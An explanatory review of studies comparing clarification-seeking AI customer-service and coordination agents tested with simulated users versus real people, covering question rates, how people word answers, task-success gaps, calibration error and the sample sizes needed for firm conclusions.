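# Clarification-seeking agents tested with simulated and real users: what the comparisons found

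## Clarification-seeking agents, simulated users and how the two conditions are compared

A clarification-seeking agent is an AI system that can ask its user a question instead of acting on its best guess. Most such agents are language models connected to tools that let them look things up or change an order or a file. Requests are often incomplete, and an agent that notices a gap can either guess or ask. Researchers usually test how well an agent makes this choice by having it talk to a simulated user, a program (now mostly a language model with a goal and instructions) that plays the user's part. To find out whether the results hold with people, they need a paired comparison, a study that runs the same agent with both simulated and human users on the same or matched tasks.

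### One return, two orders

Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "I'd like to return the water bottle I ordered." The account has two orders that include a water bottle, one from March and one from last week. The agent can start a return for the recent one, which is more likely to be the one the customer means, or ask which bottle to return. If it asks, the customer has to read the question, check the two orders and reply. A correct guess saves the customer that effort, but a wrong one opens a return on a bottle the customer wanted to keep, and somebody has to undo it.

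Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turned this trade-off into a rule in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their agent keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For each possible answer to a question, it estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the value of asking, minus the user's effort in reading and answering, exceeds the value of acting now.

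To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the agent in the bottle example gives the recent order a 70 percent chance of being the right one, and a correct return scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Acting at once then scores 0.7 on average. Asking scores 1 − c, where c is the penalty for the question and answer together, so asking is better whenever c is below 0.3. If the customer instead corrects any mistake afterwards, with a penalty k for the mistake and the correction, acting scores 1 − 0.3k on average, and asking is better only if c is below 0.3k. When cancelling a mistaken return takes one short message, k is small and asking is hardly worthwhile.

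Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe the situation as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine therefore does better by learning from the person or deferring to them.

Other papers break down the burden of asking differently. *Value of Information* (2026) weighs the ambiguity of the request and the damage a wrong action would do against the effort a question demands of the user. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, count the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task separately. In their model, the agent can also search old records while it waits for an answer, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds.

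How much an agent should ask therefore depends on how valuable the user's time is, and the prompt can change how valuable the agent takes it to be. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent whose prompt described the user as a supervisor completed 64.9 percent of the task checkpoints. When the prompt described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, the agent completed 56 percent but gained more from each question. Deciding which policy is better requires an estimate of how much each interruption burdens the user. Simulated users lose no time when interrupted, which is one reason to be especially wary of using them to test this kind of agent.

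### How a simulated user works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks, has a typical design. Each task gives the language model playing the user a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whatever saves the most money. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

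The simulated user opens with a request. After each message from the agent, the program adds that message to the conversation and has the language model write the user's next reply. The simulated user sees the messages but not what the agent does in the shop's database. The conversation ends when the simulated user writes a fixed stop phrase. A script then compares the final database with the single outcome that the instruction allows.

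Yao and colleagues ran trials and rewrote the simulated user's instructions until they found no ambiguity left, so that each task would have a single outcome. If an instruction omitted the payment method, for example, the simulated user could name a different one each time. Removing the ambiguity helps with scoring, but it also means that when an agent asks the question a task calls for, the answer is usually already in the simulated user's instructions, whereas few real customers are so well prepared.

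A role-playing simulator is a simulated user made by prompting a general language model, without any training on human user turns. A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained on what real users wrote. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, built both kinds from the same 14-billion-parameter model. They made the role-playing simulator with prompts telling the model to play a human user and avoid too much detail, and the fine-tuned one by training the model on the user turns in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Both simulators received a summary of the user's intent that the assistant could not see. A conversation ended when the simulator produced an end marker or after five exchanges, a limit long enough for 91 percent of WildChat conversations.

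Simulated users are cheap and easy to run. In 2024 Yao and colleagues paid about 23 cents per retail task for the simulated user and 38 cents for the agent. By contrast, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, planned for 35 to 40 minutes of a participant's time for four tasks of the same kind, after recruiting and screening. A simulation can run overnight and repeat the same scenario forty times, which shows whether an agent succeeds reliably or only by chance. Suh and colleagues add that simulation is safer because nobody has to talk to a half-trained model.

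### What the studies measure, and who judges

Question rate is how often the agent asks questions. Some studies count questions per conversation, while others report the share of the agent's turns that contain a question. Seshadri and colleagues do the latter and include questions of every kind. The τ-bench shop requires the customer's confirmation before a return, so a confirmation question such as "Shall I go ahead?" raises the rate as much as a clarifying question such as "Which order do you mean?"

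Task success is whether the agent met the user's goal. An automatic check, an outside judge who reads the transcript, or the user can decide this, and they do not always agree. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people carry out τ-bench tasks and then asked them whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check, participants rated 70.6 percent as successes. If a study used the automatic check for simulated users but asked real users to judge their own conversations, a difference in success rates could come from how success was judged as well as from the type of user.

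Satisfaction is the rating that the user, human or simulated, gives the interaction. Participants in the same study scored the agent from 1 to 5, said whether it had asked too few questions, too many or about the right number, and estimated the effort of answering. In the simulated condition, a language model gives these responses. Even honest human ratings can't replace measuring task success because, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who have answered clarifying questions can feel better understood and accept an answer that still has problems.

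### Level gap and effect gap

Write sim(A) for agent A's score with simulated users and human(A) for its score with people. The level gap is the difference for a single agent:

level gap of A = sim(A) − human(A)

A positive level gap means that the simulation flattered the agent. Anyone choosing between two agents, or between asking and not asking, needs something else. The effect gap compares the advantage of A over B in the two conditions:

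effect gap = [sim(A) − sim(B)] − [human(A) − human(B)]

Rearranged, the effect gap is the level gap of A minus the level gap of B. If simulated users inflate both agents' scores by the same amount, the effect gap is zero, and the simulation gives the correct difference between the agents even though each score is too high. A reversal occurs when the agent that does better with simulated users does worse with people.

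The following figures are invented. The Asker asks the user a question whenever a request is ambiguous, and the Guesser never asks. Scores are percentages of tasks completed.

| Invented case | Agent | Simulated users | People | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order holds | Asker | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Order holds | Guesser | 70 | 57 | 13 |
| Order reverses | Asker | 80 | 57 | 23 |
| Order reverses | Guesser | 70 | 63 | 7 |

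In both cases, every score is lower with real users than with simulated ones. In the first case, the Asker's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7, an effect gap of 3, so a developer who chose the Asker based on the simulated results would have chosen correctly. In the second, the 10-point lead becomes a 6-point deficit, an effect gap of 16, perhaps because people gave vague answers or gave up before the questions ended. The Asker's simulated score is 80 in both cases, so the developer could not have foreseen the reversal from the simulation.

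The simulator alone can cause this kind of unequal error. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated user to excuse one chosen agent's mistakes and accept its imperfect work. This changed scores and rankings, but none of the three existing sets of simulator-quality measures they tested detected the favouritism. They treat agreement on the ranking of agents and resemblance to human behaviour as separate properties to test.

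Two of the paired comparisons also report a calibration error, the average absolute difference between success with simulated and human users across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, weighted by group size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share) × |simulated success − human success|

The calibration error ignores the direction of the differences, so it can be large even when the level gap is zero. If a simulator's results are 20 points too high on easy tasks and 20 points too low on an equal number of hard ones, the level gap is 0 and the calibration error is 20. The calibration error also covers only one agent at a time, so it cannot reveal a reversal. Seshadri and colleagues, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues, each gave their human participants only one agent, so neither study can measure an effect gap with people.

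### How much human data a verdict needs

Simulated conversations are cheap enough to pile up until chance hardly matters. Human conversations are not. For two agents with success rates near p and n independent conversations each, the 95 percent margin on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 150 conversations per agent, the square root is 0.057 and the margin is about 11 points. In the invented reversal above, the Guesser led by 6 points with human users. The interval therefore runs from 17 points in the Guesser's favour to 5 in the Asker's, so the result doesn't show which agent is better. The 7-point lead in the other case is also within the margin.

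A study needs a little over 500 conversations per agent to distinguish an observed difference of 6 points from zero, and about 1,050 per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected 495 human conversations, which is a large number for this field. Split between two agents, those conversations would give a margin of error of almost 9 points on the difference.

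The effect gap is even less certain because it combines the uncertainty of all four scores. With 150 conversations in each cell and success near 60 percent throughout, its margin of error is nearly 16 points. Using ten times as many simulated conversations reduces that to just under 12, and narrowing it much further requires more human participants. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. Running both agents on the same tasks can narrow the margin, while having several conversations per participant can widen it. Seshadri and colleagues had each participant do four tasks, so they grouped the results by person in their statistical models.

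A non-significant human result therefore doesn't establish a reversal or prove that two agents are equally good. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant on a role-playing simulator, and its scores with that simulator rose, but people preferred it to the untrained version 50.6 percent of the time, plus or minus 4.2 points. The study detected no gain with people, but the interval of 46.4 to 54.8 percent allows for a small gain or a small loss. To claim a reversal, a study needs a human difference in the opposite direction from the simulated one, with an interval that excludes zero.

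### What else changes along with the user

Ideally, only the user differs between the two conditions. In practice, other things differ too, and each can create or hide a gap in results even when nothing is wrong with the simulated user.

The choice of tasks can affect the comparison, as can the judge, which the disagreement between participants and the automatic check showed. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, with three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five. They then reused those success rates as the simulated results. If the agent's true success rate on a task is one in five, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance, and would have scored higher on them in new runs with any user, human or simulated.

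Human and simulated scores can be compared only if they come from the same version of the agent. The human participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study talked to GPT-4o, and those in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study talked to GPT-5.2, so the difference between one study's human score and the other's simulated score is not a level gap. Even within one study, a provider may update a hosted model between the simulated runs and the human ones.

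In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the human participants could see some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use, which a τ-bench simulated user does not see, and some found the agent wordy as a result. The researchers also used a language model to check each human conversation for careful role-playing and kept only those that passed. This is sensible quality control, but it makes the sample less like real customers, some of whom are careless.

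The human data have another weakness that directly affects the study of clarification. In both studies, people played an assigned customer rather than pursuing their own errands. Seshadri and colleagues told participants to complete every request on the sheet, invent nothing beyond it and say so when they were unsure. In the other study, a participant playing a man who wanted to return an air purifier answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked him to identify the order. Someone who really owned a faulty air purifier could have searched their email for the receipt. They would also have had a reason to be annoyed at the question, and could have lost money if the agent guessed wrong.

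## How often agents ask and how people answer

Most of the evidence on how questions and answers change with real users comes from two studies that replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as returns and changes to pending orders, and 50 airline tasks, such as bookings and cancellations. In both domains, the agent has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy on what it may do for a customer. It passes a task if it leaves the database in the right state and its replies include any information the instruction asks for, such as a refund amount. A script checks the replies by searching for the expected text.

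### Who talked to which agent

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as both the agent and the simulated user, partly because it is a month older than τ-bench and so could not have seen the tasks in training. They recruited nine groups of participants. Six were in the United States, split between White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, each in three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, for which the researchers found only 22. Every participant did two harder tasks and two easier ones.

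### Who talked to which agent

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as both the agent and the simulated user, partly because it is slightly older than τ-bench, which avoids the concern that its training data included the tasks. They recruited nine groups of participants. Six were in the United States, where they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, each in three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people except the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, for which the researchers found only 22. Every participant did two of the harder tasks and two of the easier ones.

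The simulated and human users worked from the same edited instructions. The researchers replaced names with codes such as "User b63" and deleted lines about the customer's personality, so that neither the model nor the person would play a character. Each instruction also included an opening line with the customer's email address, so the agent knew who the customer was from the start.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues covered more tasks and many more simulators, but a narrower range of people. Their agent was GPT-5.2. The 451 participants all lived in the United States and were in three separate batches, each of which worked through all 165 tasks. The researchers then gave the same customer roles to 31 language models, of which 27 were role-playing simulators and four were fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation.

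One of the researchers labelled 51 of the human conversations by hand and accepted 40. The language model that screened the conversations was stricter and rejected 6 of those 40. Because the screening favoured careful participants, the difference between simulated users and ordinary customers may be larger than the study measured.

### How often the agent asked

In the January 2026 preprint of a paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July, Seshadri and colleagues report that 51.8 percent of the agent's turns contained a question when it talked to simulated users and 56.3 percent when it talked to people. The simulation therefore understated the agent's question rate by 4.5 points. It overstated the users' rate by 9 points, since simulated users asked something in 18.8 percent of their turns and people in 9.8 percent.

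The 4.5-point difference is only weak evidence that the agent asks people more often. The simulated figure comes from 90 conversations, five runs of each of the 18 tasks. Even if every turn were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 4 points, and turns within a conversation are not independent. The agent asked at a higher rate with all nine groups of people (53.9 to 58.1 percent of its turns) than with the simulated users, but every comparison uses the same 90 simulated conversations, so their agreement means less than it would if they were independent. The 9-point difference in the users' own questions is much harder to attribute to chance.

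A share of turns also depends on the total number of turns, and most groups of people had slightly shorter conversations than the simulated users did. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the agent takes half of all turns.

| User | Turns per conversation | Agent turns with a question | User turns with a question | Agent turns with a question, per conversation (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
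| Simulated | 16.2 | 51.8% | 18.8% | 4.2 |
| US, Standard American English | 15.0 | 56.6% | 11.6% | 4.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 14.9 | 56.4% | 10.0% | 4.2 |
| India | 16.3 | 57.7% | 9.9% | 4.7 |
| Kenya | 14.4 | 54.7% | 8.9% | 3.9 |
| Nigeria | 14.4 | 56.8% | 4.3% | 4.1 |

On this estimate, GPT-4o asked questions about four times per conversation, whether the user was simulated or real. The simulation therefore roughly matched how often the agent asked real users questions, at least for one agent on 18 retail tasks. But it got the users' own behaviour wrong. By the same arithmetic, a simulated user asked about 1.5 questions per conversation, while real users asked between 0.3 and 0.9.

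The count of turns with a question includes the confirmation questions that the shop requires, which are not clarifications. It can also miss requests for missing information that aren't phrased as questions. In one of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues print, for example, the agent identifies a customer by writing "Please provide your name and ZIP code". Zhou and colleagues sort only the user's questions by purpose. Neither study therefore counts the agent's clarifying questions, which is the number a developer of such an agent would most want.

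Simulated users may ask more questions partly because they are more polite, since a polite customer turns "cancel it" into "could you cancel it, please?". In Seshadri and colleagues' study, 39.2 percent of simulated users' turns contained a politeness marker such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9 percent of human users' turns. The agent was also more polite with simulated users (52.0 percent of its turns contained a marker, against 41.1 percent with humans), which suggests that the user's tone affects how the agent writes. Other habits of simulated users might also change what the agent does.

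No single simulated user could have matched all of these people, because young speakers of Standard American English asked questions in 14.5 percent of their turns, more than three times as often as the Nigerian participants of the same age.

### When the agent questions colleagues

Unlike the agent in τ-bench, which questions the person who wants something done, the agent that Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme (2025) studied in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* questions other people on that person's behalf. In their benchmark, PeopleJoin, an employee of an invented organisation asks the agent a question whose answer lies in several colleagues' documents. The agent can search the employee's own documents and a directory that roughly describes who knows what, and then it messages the colleagues it has picked. Some of them don't have the information but name somebody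 who does. In 9 percent of the 500 question-answering tasks, nobody has the information.

GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, played all the people. A language model also scored the agent's final answer 0, 50 or 100 by comparing it with a reference answer. The best agent, which also ran on GPT-4-turbo, averaged 54.8 points and 9.0 messages per task. When the researchers had it send the original question to everybody once, it used 11.4 messages and scored 34.6. When it contacted nobody, it scored 19.2. With simulated colleagues, then, asking raised the score, and choosing whom to ask and what to ask raised it considerably further. The agent did well at recognising unanswerable questions (87.5 points) and badly when a colleague referred it to someone else (38.0). GPT-4o scored 48.7 overall, and phi-3-medium, a smaller Microsoft model, scored 24.4.

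PeopleJoin also has 200 tasks in which the agent collects news articles from colleagues and writes a summary. In a review of 40 examples, Jhamtani et al. traced 38 percent of the failures to the agent not asking a follow-up question when a colleague had more than one relevant article.

To compare simulated colleagues with real ones, Jhamtani and colleagues took 100 of the question-answering tasks and, in each, had a human participant replace one simulated colleague who held information the agent needed. Five participants did 20 tasks each. The agent scored 50 with a human colleague and 44 in full simulation. Conversations averaged 10.0 messages and 198 words with a human colleague, compared with 9.3 messages and 187 words in full simulation. The researchers conclude that the simulation gives qualitatively similar dialogues and outcomes. The results are consistent with that, but the sample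 is too small to rule out a much larger difference in scores. If every answer scored either 0 or 100 and the two sets of tasks were independent, the margin of error on the 6-point difference would be about 14 points. Half marks and matched tasks make the margin somewhat narrower, while having only five participants makes it wider.

The human colleagues also asked more clarification questions than the simulated ones, though the paper gives no rate. This seems to be the opposite of the τ-bench result, where people asked fewer questions than simulators. The difference may come from the roles, because a τ-bench customer has the whole task in writing, while a PeopleJoin colleague gets a query about somebody else's problem and has to work out what it is for. The PeopleJoin participants asked more questions even though they received the same instructions and examples as the simulator. The instructions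 call for to-the-point statements, and in none of the five worked examples does a colleague ask anything back.

Questions like these can help the agent. Among 40 imperfect answers from the simulated runs, the researchers blamed a quarter on messages so badly worded or so narrow that the colleague concluded they had nothing relevant. A colleague who asks what the agent is looking for, instead of simply answering, can clear up that misunderstanding. This might explain why the agent scored higher with people, if it really did.

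### How people word their answers

Zhou and colleagues measured the customers' answers by searching every user turn for fixed words and patterns. For example, a turn counts as hedging if it contains an expression such as "maybe" or "not sure", and as a change of approach if it contains a phrase such as "on second thought". Identifiers are strings such as order numbers or email addresses. They illustrate the differences with three simulators: GPT-4o, UserLM-8B (fine-tuned to imitate users) and CoSER-8B (fine-tuned to play literary characters).

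| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
| Turns with a politeness marker | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Identifiers per turn | 2.6 | UserLM-8B 4.8 |
| Turns that hedge | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8B 3.0% |
| Turns that express certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B 10.6% |
| Turns with a change of approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1%, CoSER-8B 16.5% |

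The most striking difference is that nearly a third of people's turns were three words or fewer, while GPT-4o almost never wrote so little. An agent that has practised only on GPT-4o's full sentences has little experience with customers who answer a two-part question with one word.

How often simulated users hedged depended on the model. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, and UserLM-8B less than half as often. GPT-5-mini came close to the human rate on a subset of 50 tasks, hedging in 7 percent of turns compared with 6 percent for people. GPT-4o may have hedged more because some τ-bench instructions assign the user a personality, which a model may act out more theatrically than a paid participant would. In a luggage exchange, for example, the participant asked once whether the swap was possible, while GPT-4o, in the same role, wondered whether it was cursed and said it was crossing its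 fingers.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much users reveal early by calculating the share of their words that fall in the first two turns. On the same 50 tasks, it was 43 percent for GPT-5-mini and 32 percent for people. Short conversations inflate this share. If a user takes only three turns, two of them will contain most of the words whatever the user says, so a simulator that finishes quickly appears to front-load information even when it doesn't. The number of identifiers per turn, shown in the table, avoids this problem, but the figure the paper quotes is for UserLM-8B, and the role-playing simulators may be less extreme.

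The researchers searched for pushback using a separate set of phrases, such as "are you sure?" and "you already asked". Zhou and colleagues conclude that when a conversation goes badly, simulated users push back less than people, use less accusatory language and tend to redirect the agent politely. The evidence for polite redirection is mixed, since GPT-5-mini changed its approach in 8 percent of turns on the 50 tasks and people did so in 12 percent. The word list also includes "instead", which customers use when they want a suitcase in another colour as well as when they abandon an approach. The searches cover all of the user's turns, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent. The researchers acknowledge that the results show how common such language is, not how people react to a particular failure.

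To combine these measures, the study scores the agreement between a simulator's rate M and the human rate H as

agreement = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates score 100. By this formula, GPT-4o's hedging scores 67 and its short turns score 7. Averaging related measures gives four scores for each simulator, and comparing the three batches of people with one another gives a realistic upper limit. For communication style, the best of the 31 simulators scored 60.8 and the batches of people 87.4. For clarification, which covers hedging, certainty, pushback and the user's own questions, the best simulator (GPT-5-mini) scored 83.1 and people 88.0, so the gap is fairly small with the right model. But these scores compare averages. If one person in ten hedges constantly and the rest never do, a simulator that always hedges a little can match their average without behaving like any of them.

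### The air purifier, twice

In one example of these differences from the study, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier that doesn't work well. The participant and the GPT-4o simulator opened in much the same way, except that the simulator added a friendly greeting. The agent asked each for a name, a ZIP code and, if they had it, the order number.

The participant typed the name and the code, three words in all. The simulator gave the same name and code in complete sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent immediately found the simulator's order. The simulator confirmed that it wanted to return only the air purifier, repeated the order number, asked for a refund through PayPal and thanked the agent. The return took three user turns.

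With the participant, the first lookup failed and the agent asked again. The participant sent a user ID and the ZIP code. The agent later asked which order to return, but the participant was not sure, and the conversation lasted eight turns.

Zhou and colleagues present this as a case of a person revealing information only when prompted. That fits the order number, since the participant waited until the agent asked to say they didn't know it, while the simulator said so in advance. It doesn't fit the failed lookup, because the participant had supplied the same name and ZIP code that worked for the simulator. At least some of the extra turns therefore came from how the agent or its tools handled a terse message. This is more useful to developers than finding that people are uncooperative, because an agent can learn to handle terse messages. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate a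 pattern, so it can't show how often either cause occurs.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People also bring their problems to an assistant in a different order than simulated users do. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users with 85 different profiles. In each conversation, the user was planning a trip, a meal, a present or a course of learning. GPT-4o sorted the conversations by whether the user asked for a complete plan at the start or worked towards one step by step. Human checkers agreed with 96 percent of these labels.

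People worked step by step significantly more often than simulated users, who tended to ask for the whole plan at once, except when choosing presents. This probably affects how useful a clarifying question is. An agent that must plan a full week's itinerary at once can waste a lot of work if it guesses the budget wrong. If the user has only asked about flights so far, the user may mention the budget without being asked, and a mistake is easy to fix. Tests with simulated users could therefore make early questions look more useful than they are with people.

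The study's design allows other explanations, though. Simulated users always talked to a model from OpenAI's GPT series, while people were randomly assigned one from a pool that also included Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3. The human tasks were also more varied, with 79 sets of requirements against 22. Wang and colleagues did find that the two groups were similar in whether they explored one topic in depth or several in breadth.

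### Whether people answer, and answer correctly

Before researchers used language models to simulate users, they often tested search and shopping systems with simulated users that answered every question and were always right. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested whether real people do the same. Each participant read an Amazon product description, which then disappeared from the screen. The system tried to find the product by asking questions of the form "Is [entity] relevant to the product you are looking for?", and the participant could answer yes, no or not sure. After each answer, the system showed pictures of its 16 best guesses. Participants could stop at any time.

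The study had two conditions. In one, with 53 participants, the system ignored mistakes and always continued from the correct answer. In the other, with 48 participants, it used whatever the person had said.

| | System used the correct answer | System used the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
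| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 83.9% | 66% |

People answered more questions than one might expect, but the questions were easy and typically took four or five seconds to answer. Someone who has to look through old orders or compare two hotels to answer will presumably lose patience sooner.

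The assumption that people answer correctly fared worse. When the system acted on people's mistakes, it asked almost twice as many questions, and the share of participants who stopped because they had found the product fell by half. Different people took part in each condition, which could explain some of this but can't easily explain all of it, because the group that needed more questions made fewer mistakes. Participants made mistakes even though they had just read the description and Zou and colleagues had excluded anyone who seemed to be answering at random.

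The rate of mistakes varies a lot between studies. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports only 1.5 percent wrong answers in a similar experiment with 21 crowd workers. If mistakes were independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row would be 93 percent at that rate, 52 percent at a 12.2 percent error rate and 39 percent at 17.3 percent. So a developer who wants a simulated user to make realistic mistakes has no standard rate to copy.

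Paid participants also have a reason to reply that ordinary users lack. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, describes research on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, where some clarifying questions went unanswered and others were answered by someone other than the person who had asked for help. The person seeking help was very likely to reply when the question tried to settle an ambiguity. PeopleJoin's prompt lets its simulated colleagues skip a reply only if the agent's message is not a question.

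### What a check for correct answers can establish

Some developers of test suites in which an agent can question a simulated user, including those of InteractComp and ASPI, check whether the simulated user's answers are correct. These checks are worth doing, since an agent shouldn't lose marks because the simulator misread its own instructions. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with simulated users and attributed 40 percent of the failures to the simulated user alone.

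But people do not always answer correctly. In the same researchers' sample of 45 failed conversations with people, the user alone was responsible for 62.2 percent of the failures. A simulated user for Zou and colleagues' shopping task that always answered in line with the product description would pass any check for correctness. It would still disagree with the human participants on more than a fifth of the questions, because they answered correctly only 73.1 percent of the time in one condition and 78.3 percent in the other. The check also would not show whether people would have replied at all, or how many words they would have used.

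Zou and colleagues found that a small set of questions received almost only wrong answers, perhaps because those questions were ambiguous. If so, agents that ask unclear questions get more wrong answers from real users. A simulator that always gives the intended answer misses this effect, and adding random mistakes would not fix that, because they would affect clear and unclear questions equally. Either kind of simulator could therefore make two agents look alike when they differ mainly in how clearly they ask.

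## Task success when people replace the simulated user

In both τ-bench studies, the agent completed fewer tasks with real users than with simulated ones, as one would expect given that real users write shorter answers and get more of them wrong. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 45.2 percent with participants in the United States and 50.0 percent with the simulated user. These figures come from the benchmark's automatic check, whose result often differs from the participants' own judgment.

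### How large the difference is

The 77.8 percent is the agent's highest score with any of the 27 role-playing simulators. The agent scored higher with most of them, though not all, than with people. People and simulators each went through the 165 tasks three times, which puts the margin of error on the difference under 6 points. Chance therefore can't explain the 14.2-point gap, even allowing for the choice of the highest of 27 results.

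The gap might be wider with ordinary customers. Zhou and colleagues screened the human conversations partly on whether participants followed the task instructions and avoided inventing facts such as a user ID. Participants who break either rule will often fail the automatic check too, so excluding them probably raises the human success rate. The researchers describe no such filter for the simulators.

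The 4.8-point gap in the other study is much less certain. The simulated success rate of 50.0 percent follows from the choice of tasks, since three tasks at each of six success levels from 0 to 100 percent average 50 for any agent. It still seems a fair estimate for those 18 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues ran them again with four altered prompts, one asking the simulated user to be less polite and three giving it a name and a home city in India, Kenya or Nigeria. The agent succeeded 46.7, 55.6, 51.1 and 47.8 percent of the time, an average of 50.3. But single runs varied enough that an average of five has a margin of about 4 to 6 points, not counting any chance variation in the human results, so the true gap could be zero.

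Changing the simulator made a bigger difference than that. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate, averaged over three runs, was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may follow the user's instructions more faithfully than Sonnet 3.7, or it may have seen the tasks in training, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. Nobody ran the full retail set with people in this study, so the results don't show which simulator is closest to real users. Because the simulators' results differed by up to nearly 9 points, a τ-bench score is hard to interpret unless the developer names the model that played the user.

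### Errors that cancel out

The calibration error counts a simulator's errors in both directions, whereas in the level gap they can cancel out. Two of the six difficulty groups in Seshadri and colleagues' study show how this works. On tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, the agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of the US participants. On tasks that had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded with 39.0 percent. If these were the only groups, and equally large, the calibration error would be

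½ × |0 − 30.8| + ½ × |60 − 39.0| = 15.4 + 10.5 = 25.9 points

For the same two groups, the simulator was off by 26 points on a typical task, but the level gap is only −4.9 points (a simulated average of 30 minus a human average of 34.9). Someone who saw only the averages would think the simulator was just slightly too hard.

Across all six groups, the calibration error was 15.1 points. From the published totals, simulated success in the other four groups works out to an average of 60 percent, and human success to about 50. The sum of the absolute differences in those groups is almost the same as the net difference, so the simulator can't have understated success by more than a point or two in any of them. It overstated success at every difficulty level except the hardest.

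### Whether simulators really understate success on the hardest tasks

One of Seshadri and colleagues' main conclusions is that simulated users understate the agent's success on challenging tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. But part of the understatement would have appeared even with a perfect simulator, because the study used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to measure the agent's success with simulated users.

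Some of the tasks that failed or passed all five runs did so partly by luck, and their success rates would tend to move towards the middle in new runs, an effect called regression to the mean. The paper doesn't discuss this effect, and applying it here is an inference from how the researchers chose the tasks.

We can roughly estimate its size by assuming that the true success rates of the retail tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A task that succeeded in k of five runs would then succeed, on average, in (k + 1)/7 of new runs with the same simulator.

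| Successes in the first five runs | Recorded success | Expected success in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

On this assumption, a simulator that behaved exactly like people would still have a calibration error of about 8.6 points. Chance in how the tasks were sorted would explain nearly half of the 30.8 percent success that people had on the "impossible" tasks. It might explain more, because GPT-4o averages 68 percent on the full retail set, so the true success rates must skew high. The remaining difference could be a real fault of the simulator, such as misreading the same instruction in every run, but the evidence comes from three tasks.

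Regression to the mean explains less of the overstatement on moderately difficult tasks. The expected success rate in new runs is 57 percent, and the rate with people was 39.0 percent, so regression accounts for only about 3 of the 21 points.

The run with the less polite simulated user tests this reasoning. When Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks again using its results, 11 of the 18 changed level. They take this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if true success rates range evenly from 0 to 100 percent, about 11 tasks would change level between any two sets of five runs, even with an identical prompt. The result is what we would expect if five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty.

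To settle the matter, researchers could run new simulated conversations on the same 18 tasks and keep the original groups. In the other study, Zhou and colleagues used a better measure of difficulty, the agent's average success on each task over all 31 simulators. But they published only the combined calibration error, without the direction of the difference at each difficulty level.

### Dialect, age and country

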